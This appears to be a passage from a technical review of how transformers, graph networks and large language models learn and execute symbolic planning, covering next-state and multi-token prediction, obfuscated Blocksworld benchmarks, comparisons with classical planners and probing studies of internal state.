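The C2 limit depends on objects starting out indistinguishable, so it does not apply to a transformer that gives each name its own embedding. In the swapped Logistics state, package 1 is in truck 2, truck 2 is in city 2, and the goal is to have package 1 in city 1. One attention layer can match "truck 2" in the first two atoms, and another can detect that the cities differ.

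Unlike a graph network, a transformer must learn from data that names are arbitrary. Learning this need not stop it from checking whether two atoms contain the same object, because renaming changes every occurrence of a name together. The limits of graph networks therefore do not establish why Fritzsche and colleagues' transformers failed in Logistics.

The depth limits of graph networks apply only partly to transformers. Mao and colleagues classify transformers as relational networks, and a transformer also applies a fixed number of layers before it chooses each token. But attention can connect any two atoms directly, so information does not have to travel one atom per layer, and following a long chain may take far fewer layers than in a graph network.

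The Edge Transformer's results may be more relevant to ordinary transformers. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that its softmax attention hurts it on larger problems, because the size of the attention's output depends on the number of objects, so larger problems produce values unlike those seen in training. They did not test this by changing only the attention formula. Their closest comparison is with a graph network that links all pairs in the same way but combines messages with a smooth maximum. That network solved 75% of the Logistics problems, while the Edge Transformer solved none.

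## Changing what the network is trained to predict

A network that outputs a plan as a list of actions does not have to output the states those actions produce. In the plan for Sussman's anomaly, the fifth action, pick-up(A), is applicable because the first action cleared A and the fourth emptied the hand. Neither fact appears in the plan. The network has to infer both from earlier actions, but the training loss measures only how much probability it gives the correct action. The network can often give that action a high probability without tracking the state. After unstack(C, A), for example, put-down(C) is a good guess wherever the other blocks are.

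In long plans, this can cause what Gupta and colleagues call "state drift", where the network's implicit record of the state no longer matches the true one. Training does little to prepare the network for drift, because the earlier actions in a training example are always correct. When the network generates a plan, one wrong action leaves it with a history unlike any in its training data. Longer plans are also more likely to contain an error. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 74% of 30-action plans are free of errors, but only about 37% of 100-action plans are.

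An implicit state can be accurate. Núñez-Molina and colleagues' networks tracked atoms through hundreds of actions. But drift probably was a problem for Fritzsche and colleagues' plan-writing network in Gripper and Visitall, because it did much better there with regrounded decoding, which supplies the true state after every action. Researchers have tried to address such problems by changing what the network is trained to predict.

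### Predicting the next state

Gupta and colleagues train a model to predict the next state on the way to the goal. They describe each state by its Weisfeiler–Leman features, the colour counts from the previous section, which form a list of fixed length however many objects there are. If φ(s) is this list for the current state and φ(g) represents the goal, the prediction is

φ̂(s′) = φ(s) + f(φ(s), φ(g))

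The learned function f supplies only the change, or residual.

Gupta and colleagues call f a transition model, but it is closer to a policy because it predicts the next state a good plan would reach. The formula contains no action, so f cannot predict the effect of a particular action, such as picking up B.

To turn predictions into a plan, a program keeps the true state and uses the domain's rules to list every applicable action a, along with the state γ(s, a) that it leads to. It then chooses the action whose result is closest to the prediction:

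a = argmin ‖φ(γ(s, a)) − φ̂(s′)‖

At the start of Sussman's anomaly, there are only two candidate actions, pick-up(B) and unstack(C, A). The prediction can be badly wrong, or describe an impossible state, and still lead to the right action if it is closer to the result of unstack(C, A) than to that of pick-up(B). The model therefore never has to learn preconditions, and it has to learn effects only well enough to rank the candidates. Prediction errors cannot build up from step to step, because the program discards each prediction and continues from the true state.

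The table compares the best results on larger problems with those of Fritzsche and colleagues' plan-writing transformer, on the same test sets:

| Domain | Best next-state model | Coverage | Transformer's best decoding method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Boosted trees | 50% | Filtered | 13% |
| Visitall | Boosted trees | 100% | Regrounded | 64% |
| Gripper | LSTM | 42% | Regrounded | 79% |
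| Logistics | None | 0% | None | 0% |

An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence step by step. Boosted trees are a collection of decision trees, so the two results that beat the transformer do not come from a neural network. Neither model did well in every domain. The trees solved no Gripper problems, and the LSTM reached only 15% in Blocksworld and 72% in Visitall. The LSTM's Gripper figure is also uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues give 25% elsewhere for what appears to be the same model.

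The transformer used the true rules as well, and solved almost none of these problems without them. Under regrounded decoding, it also received the true state at every step, so state drift cannot explain the difference in Visitall. The limits on plan length may explain part of it. Fritzsche and colleagues stop after 500 tokens, or about 166 moves if each move takes three tokens, while Gupta and colleagues allow ten steps per object, or 1,210 on the largest grid. Gupta and colleagues' program also follows three candidate plans in parallel.

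Predicting the change instead of the whole next state clearly helped the trees, raising their coverage from 25% to 50% in Blocksworld and from 15% to 100% in Visitall. The features mattered at least as much. When Gupta and colleagues replaced them with a list that reserves one place for each object, coverage fell to zero in Blocksworld and Gripper and to at most 16% in Visitall.

They conclude that learning how a domain changes works better for larger problems than learning to predict actions. But they did not train a model to predict actions from the same features, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the new target from that of the new representation. Ståhlberg and colleagues' graph networks solved all of their larger Blocksworld and Gripper problems without predicting states. Those networks were trained on different data, but the result makes it doubtful that predicting states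 matters most.

The method uses little data. In Blocksworld, the models learned from one plan for each of nine small problems, whereas Fritzsche and colleagues drew training examples from every reachable state of those problems. The LSTMs have between one and two million parameters, compared with 16 million for the plan-writing transformer.

In Logistics, an LSTM solved 85% of new problems within the range of training sizes, while the best transformer solved 44%. The LSTM solved none of the larger problems. Gupta and colleagues blame the long chains of dependence between trucks, airplanes and packages. The features may also be a cause, because they come from only two rounds of colouring, and some important Logistics states would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited rounds.

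### Predicting several tokens ahead

A network can also learn to predict several future tokens at each position. Researchers have studied this mainly on path-finding tasks, where each node of a graph is one token and each edge is a permitted step. A training sequence lists the start, the goal and then a path between them. Planning has the same form if the nodes are states and the edges are actions.

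Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, analysed what next-token training learns in a simplified transformer with one layer. The score it gives to node k as the next step is the sum of two learned numbers:

score(k) = M(i, k) + V(g, k)

Here i is the current node and g is the goal. M learns which nodes are directly connected. V learns which nodes lead to each goal, but only from training paths that ended at that goal. The network does not combine paths to find other nodes that lead to the goal.

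Suppose one training path runs Q → R → S → G, with G as the goal, and a path to some other goal contains the step X → S. The network must find a path from W to G, and W leads to X and to a dead end, Y. The correct path is W → X → S → G. The network has learned the individual steps and that S leads to G. But no training path to G contains X, so V(G, X) is no higher than V(G, Y), and the network has no basis for choosing X over Y.

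Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, show how predicting two tokens can supply the missing connection. They add a table T that converts scores for the next node into scores for the node after it:

score₂(k′) = Σₖ [M(i, k) + V(g, k)] · T(k, k′)

To predict well, T has to learn which nodes are directly connected, including R → S and X → S. On the training path to G, the network must predict at Q that S comes two steps later. If it gives S too low a probability, training raises the scores of all nodes that T connects to S. This increases both V(G, R) and V(G, X), although X was never on a training path to G. The network can now choose X over Y.

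The same correction also raises M(Q, X), the weight for a step from Q to X, even though that step may not exist. This side effect was small when Zhong and colleagues fixed T to the true connections of a 100-node graph. The false steps that training can strengthen this way had an average weight of 0.16, compared with 1.90 for true steps. The new links to goals averaged 0.34, about half the 0.63 for links seen in training.

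They then trained ordinary one-layer transformers on random 100-node graphs. All single steps were in the training data, along with paths for 10% of the connected pairs of nodes. During testing, every network still wrote one token at a time:

| Position of the start | One token | Two tokens, separate outputs | Two tokens, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a training path to the goal | 92.6% | 92.0% | 94.6% |
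| One step from such a path | 86.6% | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| Two steps away | 63.8% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| Further away | 30.8% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

The middle version, a design from Meta, has a separate output layer for each future token. The improved version replaces T with a small six-layer transformer and gives it the true next node during training, so that errors in predicting the first step do not disrupt training on the second. As the theory predicts, the gains are largest where the network must combine paths, but they also depend on the network having enough capacity. On 300-node graphs, basic two-token training lowered accuracy from 56% to 50% on starts two steps away, and it helped only after Zhong and colleagues enlarged the embeddings from 120 to 320 numbers.

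The Blocksworld test has four blocks, which can form 73 arrangements. Each arrangement is one token, and each edge represents moving one block. With 500 training paths of each length from two to six, next-token training reached 77.9% and the improved version 85.7%. The version with separate outputs reached only 76.3%, so predicting an extra token does not always help.

This is a narrow form of Blocksworld. Each of the 73 arrangements is a single token that doesn't represent individual blocks or atoms, and the training data include every permitted move. The network therefore learns which arrangements are connected by a move instead of learning preconditions and effects. A fifth block would require 501 new tokens. The 2,500 training paths could also cover almost half of the 5,256 ordered pairs of different arrangements. Zhong and colleagues do not describe removing the training pairs from the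 test, so some of the success may come from memorization.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the network a new graph in every problem, so it cannot memorize a map. In the simplest task, two paths of five nodes leave the start and only one reaches the goal. A network trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, however much data it was trained on. A network trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100% with half a million examples.

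They trace part of the failure to a shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan described in 2024. During training, the network is given the correct path up to the current node. After the first step, each node has only one possible next node, so the network can predict the rest by following edges and never learns to make the one choice that requires looking ahead. Plans contain similar easy steps, such as put-down(C) after unstack(C, A).

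Huang and colleagues removed the shortcut by using trees in which the path branches at every step. Next-token training then improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. They argue that multi-token training makes working backwards easier to learn. In a simplified two-layer transformer, a good solution has the first layer attend to the goal, while the second finds the goal in the list of edges and retrieves the node before it. The extra prediction trains the first layer directly. Under next-token training, the training signal reaches the first layer only through the second, and they prove that this initially pushes the first layer away from the solution. The proof covers paths of three nodes, but a standard eight-layer transformer showed similar attention patterns on larger graphs.

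The benefit varies by task. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, where the network must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of constraints. On Countdown, where it must combine numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

None of these experiments uses lists of STRIPS actions with hidden states between them, so they don't show whether multi-token training would reduce drift. The effect would probably depend on how many tokens each action takes. If unstack C A takes three tokens, a network at "unstack" that predicts two tokens ahead reaches only the end of that action. With one token per ground action, it would reach the next action.

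### Executing one written instruction at a time

In July 2026, Futuhi and Sturtevant introduced Chain of Computation, a method that shows the network only the current step. An external memory holds the steps as written instructions. For each instruction, the network outputs an action, a new instruction and a pointer, which is the number of the instruction to read next. A pointer of −1 ends the plan.

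For Blocksworld, the algorithm takes all the towers apart and then builds the goal tower. This is the second step for Sussman's anomaly, with the format slightly simplified and towers listed from bottom to top:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | Instruction 1: unstacking; towers [A, C]; goal [C, B, A] |
| Action | Move C |
| New instruction | Instruction 2: unstacking; towers [A]; goal [C, B, A] |
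| Pointer | 2 |

B is missing from the towers because the first step already removed it. The network has to find the top block, remove it from the list and copy the goal. Once the list is empty, the network stacks the goal's blocks one by one. The full plan has six moves, but three would be enough, because the other three "move" a block to the table when it is already there.

The training examples show each step of the algorithm, including the current phase, the resulting state and where to continue. The network therefore learns to execute a strategy that Futuhi and Sturtevant chose, rather than having to infer one from finished plans. It must still predict the effects of moves, but it never has to predict whether other moves are allowed, because the algorithm always picks a permitted move.

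With 500 training problems for each size from 5 to 40, the network solved every new test problem in the Pancake Puzzle and in a version of Blocksworld that starts with a single tower. When Blocksworld could start with several towers, the network solved all but two of 1,800 problems. The network often needed far fewer examples. With 30 problems per size, it solved 92% of the single-tower problems with 40 blocks, but with five per size it solved none of them.

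Tower of Hanoi was harder. Disks move between three pegs, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The standard algorithm moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. For 1 to 15 disks, the network solved 92% of problems when training left out 5% of the individual steps, and 41% when it left out half. There is only one problem for each number of disks, so the test measures whether the network can fill in missing steps of familiar problems. Most failures came from arithmetic on the pointers. When a program did this arithmetic instead, the network solved every problem.

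Futuhi and Sturtevant also replaced the numbered memory with a stack, where the network always reads the top instruction and needs no pointers. This version solved all problems with 1 to 20 disks, although 15% of the distinct steps were left out of its training. The longest solution has 1,048,575 moves, but it is built from at most 240 different instructions. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so once it handles these instructions correctly, it can repeat them without accumulating errors.

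They support the use of short inputs with a theorem. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a later step repairs the error with probability at most c, then the probability that the computation ends wrongly is at least ε/(c + ε) in the limit of many steps. When old, irrelevant text accumulates in the input, ε rises because attention spreads over more tokens. The proof assumes a single attention layer, random contributions from the irrelevant tokens, and an input that states everything relevant in a fixed number of tokens. A plain list of actions may not meet the last assumption, because old actions may be the only record of the current state.

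None of these experiments tests the network on problems larger than those in training. The Blocksworld and Pancake tests use the same range of sizes, 5 to 40, and the Tower of Hanoi tests stop at the largest number of disks in training. Futuhi and Sturtevant report that the network fails on larger Blocksworld and Pancake problems, and that replacing one block's number with an unfamiliar one is enough to make a Blocksworld plan fail. The network fails in these cases because it has never learned what the new tokens mean.

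They also trained a network to carry out depth-first search, a general algorithm that follows one route until it gets stuck and then backs up. In new mazes of the three sizes used in training, the network completed 449 of 450 searches. To search, it has to work out which neighbouring cells are open, which is closer to learning preconditions than anything in the Blocksworld version. The network did not generalise to open maps, where routes can meet again and the search can return to places it has already visited.

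### What each method receives and what it learns

| | Next-state prediction | Multi-token prediction on state graphs | Chain of Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plans with the state after each action | Paths through the graph, including every single step | Every step of a chosen algorithm, with the resulting state |
| Help during planning | True states, applicable actions and their results | None | A memory that stores and retrieves instructions |
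| What the model must learn | Which available next state makes progress | Which states are connected and which lead to the goal | How to carry out each instruction and update the state |
| Preconditions | Supplied by the rules | Stored as separate connections between whole states | Mostly avoided by the algorithm |
| Larger problems than in training | Solves some in three of four domains | Not possible in the Blocksworld format, which has no tokens for new states | Fails |

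Next-state prediction is the only one of the three to succeed on larger problems, but it also relies most on the true rules. A fairer comparison would train the same network on the same Blocksworld problems, once for each target, and test it on problems with more blocks without a simulator. With next-state prediction, the network would then have to continue from its own predicted states, so its errors could accumulate, and its plans would be evidence of whether it had learned the effects of actions.

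## What large language models do with a domain given in the prompt

Most of the networks so far had to work out a domain's rules from examples, but a large language model usually receives them in its prompt. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the prompt contains the PDDL files for the domain and the instance, one solved problem each from Gripper and Logistics, and a short checklist that includes a reminder that every action must be applicable. The model has to apply the rules it is given, such as that stack needs a clear block to stack onto, while keeping track of the state and choosing actions that lead to the goal.

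When the prompt gives the rules of a domain, a valid plan is no evidence that the model could have learned those rules from traces. It also does not prove that the model used the rules in the prompt, because the model may already know the domain. Blocksworld, for example, is so common in textbooks and papers that a model probably does.

Models can also fill in missing rules from general knowledge. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek v4 Flash English descriptions that name the actions but omit formal preconditions and effects. The model's plans worked in a simulator for 79 of 106 problems. It solved 97% of the problems in a domain where a robot arm moves rings between pegs, and where the model has to supply the unstated rule that the arm cannot take a ring from underneath another.

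The same model did worse when it had to write the rules down. Laule and colleagues had it produce a PDDL domain and instance, which an ordinary planner then solved. This worked for 68 problems when the model had only basic tools for editing the files, and for 95 when it could also run the planner and get feedback on the resulting plans. Some of the failures were syntax errors, but in 19 cases the planner found a plan that did not work in the simulator, so the written rules were wrong.

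### Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known obfuscated domain is Mystery Blocksworld, part of a benchmark called PlanBench. It replaces the Blocksworld names with unrelated English words, so that pick-up becomes attack:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick-up(x) | attack(x) |
| Preconditions | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | province(x), planet(x), harmony |
| Adds | holding(x) | pain(x) |
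| Deletes | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | province(x), planet(x), harmony |

Changing the names in a planning domain makes no difference to a symbolic planner, but it greatly lowered the scores of language models in 2023. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks, described in English with one solved example. It solved 34.3% with the usual names, 4.3% with misleading names and 2% with random ones. Asking it to write out the state before and after each action raised the score only to 35.6% with the usual names and 9% with misleading ones. They concluded that the models relied mainly on matching patterns.

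Some newer models have nearly solved Mystery Blocksworld. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which now includes models from 2026, reports 97.0% for Gemini-3-flash but only 33.3% for GPT-5.4. The low score is probably due more to how GPT-5.4 was run than to what it can do. Across four PlanBench domains, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 77%. One likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 did little or no reasoning before it answered.

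La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate the problems into PDDL, with up to four rounds of corrections, and then gave the result to a planner. The score on Mystery Blocksworld rose to 100%, so the model had understood the renamed rules and its failures came from planning with them.

These percentages are less reliable than those of 2023, because another language model graded the plans by comparing them with a reference plan, whereas Valmeekam and colleagues used the validator VAL. Such a grader may reject a valid plan that differs from the reference, and its scores for GPT-5.4 on Mystery Blocksworld varied by six points when it graded the same plans again.

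### Frontier models against classical planners

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and all can be solved in 16 actions or fewer. Corrêa and colleagues tested models on much harder problems in November 2025, and again with newer models in 2026. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 actions. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

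For comparison, they ran three classical planners for up to 30 minutes per problem. Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, did best. In the table, "renamed" means that random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects:

| Problems solved, out of 45 | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
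| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total, out of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

With the usual names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners. With random names it solved 14 fewer, only three behind the planner Scorpion Maidu. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 problems with the usual names and 93 with random ones. Models improved quickly between generations. GPT-3.5 solved no problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the usual names and none with random ones. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores are not an upper limit.

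The language models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same short patterns of actions. They were far behind in Rovers and also trailed in Miconic, where all three planners solved every problem. The strategy in Miconic is simply to fetch each passenger and take them to the right floor, but plans can have more than 1,400 actions, so the models probably failed because of plan length rather than poor choices of action.

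Even so, some of the plans are impressively long. GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 actions.

A classical planner uses one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and solves many of these problems within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than classical planners, even when they solve as many problems.

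### What the obfuscation gap measures

Renaming leaves the structure of a problem intact, so the drop in a model's score measures how much it depended on the original names. For example, the word "unstack" suggests what the action does, so a model may succeed without reading the preconditions closely. Familiar names can also cue a strategy learned in training. Random strings are also harder to copy and tell apart, which could lower the score of even a model that reasons well about relations.

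Gemini 3.1 Pro needed many more reasoning tokens for renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Some of the 14 lost problems may therefore be due to the token limit rather than a misunderstanding of the rules.

A small gap does not rule out memory either, because a model can recognize a domain by its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning often identified Sokoban, for example, from the pattern of an agent pushing things around a grid. It consistently recognized four of the renamed domains and never recognized the other four. If recognition were the main reason for its high score on renamed problems, it should have lost more in the domains it did not recognize:

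| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Usual names | Renamed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 | 97 | 7 |
| Not recognized: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 | 134 | 7 |

The model lost the same number of problems in both groups. In the domains it did not recognize, it lost 4, 1, 1 and 1, and Corrêa and colleagues argue from this that recall cannot explain the whole result. The comparison is rough, though. The model attempted each problem only once, and its Transport score rose by four after renaming, so chance alone can shift a domain's score by several problems. A model may also use a remembered strategy without naming the domain it comes from.

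The models probably use both memory and reasoning. In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often follows the textbook strategy of putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch. New problems don't prevent this, since the strategy works for any instance. But even if the strategy came from memory, the model still has to reason about relations when a name like pick-up is replaced with a random string. It must match the strategy to the written rules, work out which block is on which from a shuffled list of atoms, and track hundreds of changes without a mistake.

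### Names chosen to mislead

Some names make planning harder for language models than random strings do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. The small model proposes a new vocabulary, a version of DeepSeek tries to plan with it, and the small model receives a reward when the plan is wrong. A solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution.

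They tested the names on Blocksworld and on Unlock, where an agent in a grid has to fetch a key and open a door:

| Names | DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | o4-mini, Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1, Unlock | o4-mini, Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 92% | 83% | 93% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% | 73% | 57% |
| Meant to mislead, no training | 55% | 72% | 63% | 70% |
| Trained to mislead | 33% | 40% | 14% | 16% |

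The rules are the same in every row, but a model's score changes with the names, so it has no single "obfuscated" score. Names that look misleading to a person, or to an untrained model, are not always worse than random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score drops only slightly with random strings, but it might drop more with names trained against it, which Obadinma and Zhu did not try.

When asked what each misleading name stood for, DeepSeek-R1 guessed most of the meanings correctly, and it planned well again once the problems were rewritten with its guesses. The prompt therefore contained enough information for the model to understand the rules, but the model did not reliably use that information while planning. This result does not settle whether models translate the names internally.

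Replacing only some of the names has a smaller effect. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems several times, replacing more of the names with meaningless ones each time. It solved 67.5% with none replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. Forty problems are too few to trust the steps in between, but the overall drop is fairly clear. The additional failures were malformed or inapplicable actions, so meaningful names helped this model obey the preconditions, not just choose a good strategy.

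### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. In most of their Blocksworld problems, a few goal blocks lie buried in different towers and must form a new tower. The shortest plan is then easy to describe: move everything above the goal blocks to the table, and stack the goal blocks in order. If T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b, its length is

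C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

In one problem, block b3 must go on block b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16. Moving a block takes two actions, so moving these ten and then b3 takes 22.

| Problems | Number | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 towers of growing height, one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Height, number of towers and goal blocks all growing | 33 | 16 | 16 |
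| Growing number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Growing number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

Gemini failed on most of these problems, many of which are very large. Its valid plans were usually the shortest possible when each tower had at most one goal block, but usually longer than necessary when each had two. With two, a shortest plan moves some goal blocks straight onto the new tower as soon as they are uncovered, instead of putting them on the table first. Most of the valid plans that were not the shortest possible were 20 to 35% too long.

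This looks more like careful execution of a good strategy than a search for the shortest plan. Successful plans took about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of their length, whereas a search through alternatives would normally need more tokens per action as problems grow. Shortest plans are hard to find in Blocksworld in general, but the problems with one goal block per tower avoid this difficulty, and a short program could solve all of them.

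Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini beat classical planners on these problems. But the planners had only 60 seconds each, compared with the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed, so the result is weak evidence of what the planners can do.

A second version of the problems disguises the blocks more thoroughly than renaming does. The table becomes the root of a graph, the hand becomes a "transfer node", and a clear block becomes a leaf, a node with nothing attached below it. Gemini solved 14 of the 48 tall-tower problems in this form, compared with 13 in the original, and 14 of the 33 problems in which everything grew together, compared with 16. It clearly did not need the words "block" and "stack". But "leaf", "attach" and "detach" are meaningful too, and trees are familiar from writing about data structures, so this version still contains hints, though different ones.

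### Questions about single preconditions and effects

Good plans are weak evidence that a model can judge in general whether an action is applicable. *ACPBench* (2024) tests this ability directly, with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about whether an action is applicable and what is true after the action. In a harder version, the model must write the answer itself.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used the harder version to test models with openly available weights, on 130 questions of each type from 13 domains. These are some results for Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning:

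| Type of question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Checking a given plan | 93.1% |
| The effects of an action in a given state | 76.2% |
| Which atoms can be reached | 56.9% |
| Which actions are applicable in a given state | 39.2% |
| Which actions can ever become applicable | 6.9% |

A model can check plans well and still do badly on applicability, probably because the applicability question asks for a complete list. If a model judged each of 20 possible actions correctly 95% of the time, it would get the whole list right only 36% of the time. Results from the other formats support this explanation. Averaged over the models, accuracy on applicability was 15.5% when they had to write the list and about 82% when they only had to answer yes or no, where guessing would give 50%.

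A classical planner needs the complete list of actions applicable in a state because it searches through the alternatives. A language model that writes a plan from a known strategy needs only one suitable action at a time, so it can plan well even if it can't list the others.

Huang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B write a Python program that encodes each problem and explores its states. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 13.1% on the effects of actions and from 39.2% to 27.7% on applicable actions. For the questions about reachable atoms, just over half of the programs contained errors in the translation or the exploration, but whenever a program explored the states correctly, the final answer was right. So this model could often apply a rule it could not write correctly in code, much as DeepSeek v4 Flash planned better from English than from its own unaided PDDL. Huang and colleagues did not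 test the largest commercial models, and GPT-5.4's success at translating Mystery Blocksworld suggests that stronger models, at least with some feedback, have less trouble writing the rules down.

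## What trained models represent internally

Scores on plans and questions depend only on what a model outputs. Even the test actions that Núñez-Molina and colleagues use to reconstruct states rely on the network's predictions. Researchers can also examine the hidden states a network computes for each token in each layer and check whether these contain the facts of the planning problem.

### Probes and interventions

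The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a hidden state. To build one for clear(C), a researcher runs the network on many partial plans, saves a hidden state h from each, and labels it according to whether C was clear at that point. The network itself stays fixed. Training finds a list of weights w and a constant b for the prediction

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on examples outside its own training data, a weighted sum of the numbers in h is enough to tell whether C is clear.

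Decoding information from a hidden state with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could accurately decode the count from the hidden states for parts of the image containing objects, but changing those hidden states did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

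A powerful probe can also work out the fact by itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) decoded the locations of objects from short stories in which people carry things between rooms. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B was right 42.0% of the time. A second decoder reached 98.1%. It tracks people and holders from sentence to sentence and has a built-in rule that carried objects move with their carrier. But the same decoder reached 98.5% when Liu bypassed the language model's layers and gave it only the input embeddings of each sentence. The decoder was doing the tracking, so its high score doesn't show whether the language model was also tracking the objects.

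To find out what information a network uses, researchers change its hidden states and watch the output. In activation patching, they replace part of the network's computation on one input with the corresponding part from another. For example, a researcher could copy a hidden state from a plan in which C is clear into a plan in which it is not, and see whether the network now accepts stack(B, C). *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses activation patching alongside probes.

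Another method erases what a probe can detect:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After this step w·h′ is zero, so the probe can no longer distinguish the two cases, while everything at right angles to w stays the same. If the network's behaviour changes, the erased information probably mattered. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that such a test has to remove all of the information, since the network may contain a second copy, and leave unrelated information unchanged.

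### What fine-tuned planners encode

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on plans and applied linear probes to it. The domains were Blocksworld with three to five blocks and a reduced Logistics with one airplane, two cities, and three or four packages. They used three kinds of training data: plans from the planner Fast Downward, short random walks, and random walks that never revisit a state. Each random walk's final state served as its goal. On new problems of the same size, the resulting models averaged between 97% and 100% valid plans.

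To create data for the probes, the researchers stopped each plan at a random step and appended every possible next action in turn, applicable or not. One set of probes predicted whether the appended action was applicable from the average hidden state over the action's tokens. Often over 90% of the actions were inapplicable, so the researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of applicable actions found with the share of "applicable" predictions that are correct. A probe that always predicts "inapplicable" scores zero. The trained probes reached about 1.0 by the middle layers in both domains, whichever data the model was trained on.

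Individual atoms were harder to decode. In Blocksworld, the probes recovered most predicates fairly well and the empty-hand predicate perfectly, but they recovered on(x, y) poorly. In Logistics, they did worst on the predicate for a package's location. Emami and colleagues suggest that the balance of true and false examples may be part of the reason, because the hand is empty about half the time while any particular on(x, y) is usually false.

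The action's name alone is also enough to explain the probe's perfect score for the empty hand. The probe predicts the state after an action from the hidden states over that action's own tokens, and put-down and stack always leave the hand empty, while pick-up and unstack never do. Decoding on(A, B) after an unrelated action, by contrast, requires information from earlier in the sequence.

An action's name alone doesn't determine whether the action is applicable, so the applicability probes are better evidence that the model has combined the action with the state. However, Emami and colleagues do not report the same probes on Gemma before the extra training, so it is unclear how much of this the training added. They also analysed only valid plans, so the results don't show what the hidden states look like when the model makes a mistake.

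### When hidden states and output probabilities disagree

Emami and colleagues then tested whether the model's output probabilities separate applicable from inapplicable actions. At a random step, they ranked all possible next actions by the average log probability of their tokens, and counted a success only if every applicable action ranked above every inapplicable one. They also tested the models' plans on Blocksworld problems with six to ten blocks:

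| Training data | Correct ranking, Blocksworld | Correct ranking, Logistics | Goals reached with 6 blocks | With 8 blocks | With 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Plans from a planner | 9% | 4% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

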